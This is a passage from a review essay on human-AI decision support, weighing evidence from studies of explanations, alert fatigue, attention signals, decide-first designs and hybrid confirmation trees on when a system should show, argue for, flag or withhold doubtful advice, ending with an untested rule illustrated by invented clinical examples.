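Students who saw how the system had calculated its scores took 15.7 seconds and rated their workload at 52.9, while those who saw only the finished scores took 19.9 seconds and rated it at 59.3. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple symbols in the fuller display. Students with no added information were faster still, at 14.2 seconds, so the abstract's statement that increased information led to faster decisions refers only to the comparison between the two displays. The effect of reasons on decision time and workload also varies between tasks. *Transparent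 systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and others in which greater transparency made people working with automation faster and more accurate, but also more dependent on it.

The recommendations in this experiment were about as accurate as the students, and feedback after every mission helped the students learn when to be wary. Without feedback, doubtful advice would probably help less for the same decision time.

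An older experiment tested what happens when the doubt is in the reasons themselves. Despite its title, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, did not study withheld recommendations. People accepted or rejected wines with help from a system that scored quality from 0 to 100 using five chemical measurements, some of them imprecise. The score was always on the screen, and the researchers varied how the system explained it:

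- **Baseline:** a bar for each measurement showed how much it raised or lowered the score.
- **Show:** the bars came with figures for how uncertain each contribution was.
- **Suppress:** the system shrank the contributions of imprecise measurements and gave more weight to the others.
- **Both:** the system suppressed uncertain contributions and showed the uncertainty that remained.

In one example of suppression, the alcohol reading could be off by one percentage point, so its contribution fell from 2.5 points to 1.3. Each of the 131 people in the analysis judged 15 borderline wines with each of two versions, either two of these or one of these and one without explanations.

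Showing the uncertainty increased the time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and didn't improve decisions. People got 12.0 of 15 wines right, not significantly different from the baseline of 12.6. With suppression, they got about 13.9 right, a significant improvement over the baseline, and didn't take significantly longer. With both suppression and uncertainty shown, they got about 13.6 right, which was not significantly better than the baseline.

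But Wang and colleagues kept the system's scores accurate for every wine, so following it more closely would also have made people more accurate. Suppression may have improved accuracy this way. It changed the total score as well as the bars, and in interviews some people raised their own estimates when they saw the score move further above the cut-off of 50. If the system had been wrong, a tidier explanation might have misled them just as quickly.

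### Reading the reasons instead of the case

Unlike decision times, eye-tracking can give some clues about which part of the work a user has skipped. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, to accept or decline an AI's suggestions for improving a shift plan. Each person considered six suggestions with explanations and six without. The explanations were as short as "reduction of overstaffing".

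| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at the advice | 28 s | 42 s |
| Average time looking at the shift plan | 124 s | 104 s |
| Median share of viewing time on the plan | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Confidence, out of seven | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced checking the plan and served more as reassurance than as evidence. That is plausible, and people who read reasons in the fact-checking experiment described earlier also opened fewer documents. But only the change in shares was statistically reliable. Because the shares have to add up to 100%, extra text beside the advice would lower the plan's share even if people checked the plan as thoroughly as before. Rollwagen and colleagues also don't report which suggestions were good, so the study can't show whether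 looking less at the plan did any harm.

Gegoff and colleagues found a similar but very small effect. Their students also had to say whether the system's information was accurate, and they were right 94% of the time without a recommendation and 93% with one.

The hospital staff also used forecasts of how many nurses each shift would need. When the forecast came with a band showing the range of likely values, their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 out of seven. Many misread the band and took the day where it was highest, not widest, as the most uncertain. Even some who understood it didn't know how to act on it, although one planner said they would schedule spare staff when absences were hard to predict. A statement of doubt takes attention every time it appears, and it helps users only if they can understand it and act on it.

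### Many messages a day

Three seconds per decision matters when a system interrupts someone thousands of times a year and alert fatigue sets in. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. In about 431,000 patient visits, the clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

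Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. If extra reminders cause the 30% drop, adding one can reduce the number a clinician accepts. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.60 per visit. With a fourth, her acceptance rate would drop to 14% and she would accept 0.56. With only two, it would rise to about 29% and she would accept 0.57, almost as many as with three.

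However, the study compared different clinicians without changing how many reminders they received. Low acceptance may also cause some of the repeated reminders, because a clinician who doesn't act on a reminder is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit.

Clinicians with more patients or visits were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Alert fatigue therefore seems to depend more on the number and repetition of messages than on how busy clinicians are or how long they have known an alert. This fits the assumption in Steyvers and Mayer's model that needless advice reduces attention. It is also a reason for a system to withhold a recommendation it doubts if the user has already rejected it for the same patient.

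Later evidence from hospitals also links alerts to extra work. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. Staff ignored some alarms and sometimes switched them off. A lack of alerts can be tiring too. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) complained of needing six clicks to find one answer when no alert supplied it. The clinician said that doctors would welcome a single message telling them that all the blood tests were back.

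Experts can also lose interest in advice when volume isn't the main problem. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022), a field study of how professionals deal with opaque tools, describes radiologists who stopped engaging with AI results. The study covered three departments of a large American hospital, where radiologists used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. If an opaque result contradicts a radiologist's own reading, she has to work out what might have produced it, and ignoring the tool is quicker. Leaving out the reasons may therefore shift work to the expert instead of removing it, whereas withholding the result would avoid that work.

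### Filtering alerts and counting what gets lost

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) cites studies in which clinicians overrode more than 90% of medication alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that clinicians override alerts for many reasons, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and sound clinical judgment. A high override rate therefore does not by itself show that a system could withhold most of its alerts with little harm.

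*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease 742 times out of 1,243, or 59.6%. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. If they did, the alert was useful, but a filter that learned only from override rates would have hidden it.

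*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) notes that filters trained on each prescriber's responses to alerts have proved feasible in single-site studies. But a filter that hides the alerts a doctor is likely to ignore will also hide those she is wrong to ignore, which are the ones she most needs to see.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) concludes that hospitals can cut the number of alerts without compromising patient safety. But showing that a filter is safe takes a lot of data because serious harm is rare. Suppose a hospital audits 300 alerts that its filter withheld and finds that none would have prevented harm. When an audit finds no such cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of alerts audited, so up to 1% of withheld alerts could still have mattered.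 The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study typically received about 1,000 drug warnings a year. If a filter hid half of them, the audit result would be compatible with five harmful omissions per clinician per year. Override rates would not capture these omissions because they cover only alerts that clinicians see.

### When time is short

When missions arrive faster than anyone can handle them, the best strategy is the one that produces the most correct decisions per minute. In a rough comparison based on Gegoff and colleagues' results, students made about 3.5 with the basic facts, 3.6 with a bare recommendation and 3.2 with a recommendation and reasons. Adding reasons lowered the rate because they improved accuracy too little to make up for the extra time they took.

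This changes if mistakes do damage. Suppose each wrong decision cancels the value of *k* correct ones. The value produced per second is then

**(accuracy − k × error rate) / decision time**

With these figures, giving reasons works better than giving only the recommendation once *k* reaches about 1.5 to 2. So even with an endless queue, reasons are worth reading if a mistake does about twice as much harm as a correct decision does good, which is probably true of most hospital decisions. Emergencies are different when the delay itself does harm, as when a missile will arrive before the officer finishes reading.

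Those recommendations were right 82.5% of the time, and doubtful ones would be right less often. If the students were right on 84% of the missions and the advice on only 50%, the break-even ratio from the first section would be about 5. To break even, the students would have to accept right advice about five times as readily as wrong advice. Withholding the advice is better here, because they couldn't tell right from wrong advice from a bare recommendation and wouldn't have time to check any reasons.

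But time pressure also makes people less accurate on their own, which can make the same doubtful advice worth showing. In an invented example, a system's recommendation about an approaching aircraft has a 65% chance of being right. An officer with five minutes to decide is right 80% of the time alone, so the break-even ratio is about 2.2 and the system should stay silent unless he can tell good advice from bad. With ten seconds, he is right 55% of the time alone, the ratio falls to about 0.7, and he would do better to accept every recommendation. The system should then show the recommendation without arguments, because reading them would use up the time he needs to act.

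When time is short, it is therefore better for the system to stay silent if the user can decide quickly and well alone, and to give a recommendation without arguments if she can't and the doubtful advice is still better than her hurried guess. A threshold that suits a clinic with half an hour per patient may be too strict for an emergency department, even if both use the same system.

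## Designs that lie between arguing and withholding

A decision-support system can show the reasons behind a doubtful recommendation without the recommendation itself, or signal only that the case needs a closer look. It can also show the recommendation later, or count it as a vote without showing it to the people deciding. Each design is meant to keep some of the value of doubtful advice while avoiding a known weakness of showing or hiding it.

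### Arguments without a recommendation

Reasons attached to a recommendation can make people agree with it more often without helping them catch its mistakes. One remedy is to give the reasons without the recommendation. The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed this kind of evaluative support, in which the system helps users weigh competing possibilities. For the breathless patient, the screen would list the findings for and against pneumonia and for and against heart failure, and leave out the score of 56.

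Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose a design modelled on a court. The clinician sees two competing diagnoses, with a persuasive argument for each, and decides between them. One variant uses a single system to present both diagnoses, while the other has two systems argue against each other. In the planned test, medical students and clinicians work through five cases with an ordinary recommendation and explanation, then five with one of the two variants. The test measures accuracy, confidence and, with a new 22-item questionnaire, how much participants feel the decisions are their own. A related experiment by Fregosi and Cabitza applies the idea, which they call Judicial AI, to classifying content. Both studies were still in progress when the researchers described them, so there are no results yet. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the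 fixed order will make the medical study hard to interpret, because practice with the first five cases could affect the last five.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in doubtful cases the system's first choice is right 50% of the time, and one of its first two choices is right 80% of the time. To do better than always following the first choice, a clinician judging between the two has to pick the right diagnosis in more than 62.5% of the cases where it is one of them, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the arguments for both are equally persuasive, she needs knowledge of her own to choose. In the 20% of cases where both diagnoses are wrong, the arguments may distract her from the right one.

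The closest thing to a test of evaluative support is an experiment on misinformation. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues (2025) asked 99 people to judge posts on a simulated social network with help from a chatbot. Each person judged five posts with each of two versions of the chatbot. One version opened with a recommendation, for example that the post probably contained misinformation. The other opened only with a statement that there were many different opinions and pieces of information about the post, and a question about how it could help.

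| | Recommendation | Evaluative support |
|---|---|---|
| Posts judged correctly | 82% | 76% |
| Messages sent per post | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| Trust (1 to 6) | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| How well people felt they could follow the system (1 to 6) | 3.87 | 3.75 |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.010) and messages (p = 0.026) were statistically significant, and the other two were not. Mortaga and colleagues suggest that people who engaged more with the arguments may have become less sure of themselves and made more mistakes. They didn't measure confidence, so this is a guess.

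The experiment is a weak test of Miller's idea because participants had to ask the evaluative version for arguments. Some never sent a message, so they got no support. The study also had no condition without a chatbot, so it can't show whether evaluative support was better than no support.

Mortaga and colleagues don't report how often the recommendations were right, which matters a great deal for doubtful advice. Suppose the recommendations in the study were nearly always right, and that a wrong one does about twice as much harm as a right one does good, as in the personnel experiments. The six-point advantage would then disappear if accuracy fell to about two-thirds. The result therefore supports showing good recommendations but doesn't settle what to do with poor ones.

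Fregosi and colleagues also describe proposals for systems that challenge the user's view. "Reflection machines", for example, give the user counterarguments to their first intuition. This could suit a system that has a sound objection but can't offer a reliable answer of its own. A low result on the blood test for heart strain is a good reason to question a diagnosis of heart failure, even if the system can't tell what else is wrong with the patient.

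### A signal to look again

Evaluative support takes time to read, and a user who doesn't know what to ask may get little from it. A simpler design only marks the cases that deserve more thought. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, from INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania, call this an attention signal, as opposed to an action signal, which tells the user what to do. Their 2025 paper, *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, compares the two in chess, where a computer can measure the quality of every move.

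About 300 players from 55 countries took part, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked those moments as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

Both signals led to better play than no help, and action signals improved the immediate move more. But players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed an action signal, whereas they played better on the moves that followed an attention signal. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' summary for INSEAD Knowledge, calls the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attributes it to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. One participant admitted to getting lazy and trusting the suggested moves without calculating.

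Another possible cause is that the computer's best move leads to a position the player doesn't understand. A hospital could have the same problem if a correct recommendation started a treatment whose next steps the clinician had not thought through.

Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals, which suggested a move, from attention signals, which only marked when to think harder. Novices got less of the benefit and often needed to be told the move. Because the suggested moves were extremely accurate, the experiment compared attention signals with about the best recommendations a system could give. Attention signals would probably have compared better with doubtful suggestions.

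But a system that doubts its advice can't send quite the same signal. The chess computer had found a strong move, so players who saw its signal knew there was something to find. A system that is unsure about a chest X-ray can only signal that the case is difficult. The notices of deferral described earlier did this, and they helped people with the Serengeti photographs but left clinicians less accurate than they were unaided. A more specific signal, such as "Check whether the shadow is new," might do better because it gives the clinician something to do, doesn't favor a diagnosis, and is hard to mistake for an all-clear.

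### Advice after the user's own answer, or on request

If the harm comes from seeing advice too early, the system can show the same recommendation later. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept advice. Users had to wait for the recommendation, ask for it, or commit to an answer before seeing it. Spillner and colleagues summarize the results as showing that deciding first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people also reported less trust in the system. They cite two other studies in favor of deciding first. In one, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. In the other, people who decided first made better decisions than those who immediately got advice with an explanation.

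Spillner and colleagues' own experiment, published in March 2026, found the opposite. Of the 298 people in their analysis, 152 saw the AI's prediction about each student immediately and 146 had to make their own prediction first. The abstract reports only no evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, but in the analysis, people who decided first were significantly more likely to agree with wrong predictions (p = 0.001), with odds about 1.6 times as high. Their agreement with all predictions rose much less, and the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.06). So the increase seems to have come mainly on the wrong predictions.

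Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to a second opinion. The p-value makes the result look more secure than it is. Only four of the AI's 15 predictions were wrong, and everyone saw the same four, so something particular to those students' records could have produced the result. The study also used the older count of over-reliance, which includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided, and its participants risked nothing by being wrong.

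Explanations also slightly raised reported trust among people who decided before seeing the AI's prediction (3.34 on a five-point scale with explanations, 3.20 without), but slightly lowered it among people who saw the prediction immediately (3.09 with, 3.25 without). They had no significant effect on over-reliance in either group. The explanations listed the three facts that best fitted the prediction, so people never saw the reasons against it.

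Deciding first also takes longer. The people who did it spent 2.6 more minutes on the session, or about ten seconds per student. In return, the hospital would at least get a record of what the clinician thought before seeing any advice. Policies that predict whether advice will help a particular user depend on that record, as do measurements of hit rates and false-alarm rates. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first decision only when the AI's confidence is low. That would save time on routine cases, but users would soon learn that the request, too, signals that the system is unsure.

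Putting advice behind a button spares users who don't want it, but this gave little protection in the film-question experiments, where people pressed the button for most questions. In the email experiment, people who asked for advice nearly always followed it. A user who has asked for an opinion may be reluctant to reject it, so a button does little to make her examine doubtful advice more critically.

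### Combining independent judgments

All of these designs still require someone to judge advice, or signals about advice, and people are poor at it. Berger and colleagues avoid the problem by never showing the AI's judgment to the people who decide. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", a person and an AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and breaks the tie, so the final answer is always one that a human chose unaided.

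If all the people are equally accurate and everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

**pH·pAI + pH·(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH**

This is the formula from the first section with pH in place of the hit rate and 1 − pH in place of the false-alarm rate. Ordinary advice relies on the user's skill at judging advice, which the tree replaces with a second person's skill at the task.

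To test the tree, Berger and colleagues recombined decisions from the ten datasets. They formed every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without help and worked out what each pair would have decided together with the AI. The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

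They also compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people had seen explanations, which add more than 50,000 decisions. The tree was more accurate in 11 conditions, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those last three all involved the fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time on their own, so a tiebreaker was little better than chance. For dermatologists, adding explanations to plain advice did not improve accuracy, while the tree raised it by 3 points.

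The tree's advantage over advice depends on the tiebreaker's accuracy. With a highly accurate tiebreaker, the tree beat advice by 17 points for the least accurate third of people and by 5.6 points for the most accurate third. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, everyone did slightly worse with the tree than with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgment and save its best diagnosticians for the disagreements.

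For doubtful recommendations, though, the tree has a serious weakness, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead the second person as well. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The tiebreaker did better when the AI was right and the first person wrong, siding with the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who received correct advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34% of the time.

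The next table shows estimated effects at other levels of AI accuracy, calculated from the average effects for right and wrong AI judgments. Each figure is the change in percentage points compared with one person working alone.

| How often the AI is right | Advice | Hybrid confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| 77% (the datasets' average) | +3.0 | +8.3 |
| 60% | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| 50% | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 40% | −1.0 | −4.0 |

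The tree's advantage is largest when the AI is reliable, and it disappears when the AI is right a little over half the time. Below that point, the hospital would pay for a second clinician and get worse decisions than one clinician would make alone. The estimates assume people would respond to doubtful cases as they did to ordinary ones. If doubtful cases are harder for people too, the tree could do even worse.

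The comparison also gives the tree one advantage, because it uses an extra person in about a third of cases while the advised user has nobody to consult. A fairer test would give her a second opinion when she disagrees with the AI. Also, nobody in the datasets knew that they were breaking a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, which might make her more careful or just less decisive.

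### A rule for choosing

The findings so far suggest a rule for when a system should show a doubtful recommendation alone, argue for and against it, flag the case, or withhold the advice. The choice depends on how reliable the system is on similar cases, how well the user can check its reasons, and how much time she has. This rule is a synthesis of the findings and is untested.

1. Estimate how often the system and the user are right on such cases, with the user working alone in the time available. Dividing her odds of being right by the system's odds gives the break-even ratio.
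2. If the ratio is below 1, show the recommendation. Add reasons only if she has time to read them and can check them.
3. If the ratio is above 1, present arguments on both sides, provided that she has time to read them and that they help her enough. They help enough if her hit rate divided by her false-alarm rate is higher than the break-even ratio.
4. If arguments would not help enough but there is time for another look, a test or a colleague's opinion, flag what is unsettled and keep the recommendation back.
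5. If there is no time for that either, withhold the advice. Leave a fixed mark on the screen to show that none is available, so that she doesn't mistake the silence for an all-clear.

The following invented examples all concern a pneumonia score that is right 60% of the time. The fifth column shows what would happen if the clinician saw the advice in the most useful form she has time to read.

| Situation | Right alone | Break-even ratio | Hit and false-alarm rates | Correct decisions gained or lost per 100 | Choice |
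|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior doctor, 30 seconds | 50% | 0.67 | 0.60 and 0.50 | +8 | Show |
| Specialist who can check the reasons, ten minutes | 70% | 1.56 | 0.70 and 0.30 | +4 | Argue |
| Specialist who can't check the reasons, ten minutes | 70% | 1.56 | 0.75 and 0.65 | −5 | Flag |
| Specialist, 30 seconds | 70% | 1.56 | 0.60 and 0.50 | −3 | Withhold |

The score is equally doubtful in every row, but the best response differs. The junior doctor is no better than anyone else at judging the bare score, but she benefits from it because it is right more often than she is. The specialist in the last row responds to the score exactly as the junior doctor does, but does worse as a result.

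The third row is the hardest to settle, because the value of a flag depends on what the specialist does next. Suppose she asks a second specialist to decide whenever she and the system disagree, which happens in 46 of every hundred cases. If everyone's errors are independent, the specialists gain about four correct decisions per hundred cases. If the second specialist is misled as often as Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers were, they lose about two. A scan or a blood test would be a better use of the ten minutes, since it adds information that neither the specialists nor the system had.

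The rule depends on accurate estimates of these rates. A hospital could measure them in a trial that included some wrong recommendations, by asking clinicians for their answer before and after they saw each recommendation. It should not rely on clinicians' own ratings of their skill, since the self-described experts in the finance experiment were only slightly more accurate than the others. If missing pneumonia is worse than treating it needlessly, the hospital also has to give missed cases more weight when it compares gains and losses, which could change the choice in any row.

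Users would also start to draw conclusions from the system's choice of display. A junior doctor who gets a bare recommendation may think the system is confident, when under the rule it means only that her own quick guess is likely to be worse. Showing the 60% figure beside the recommendation would correct that impression, and she could read it in about a second.
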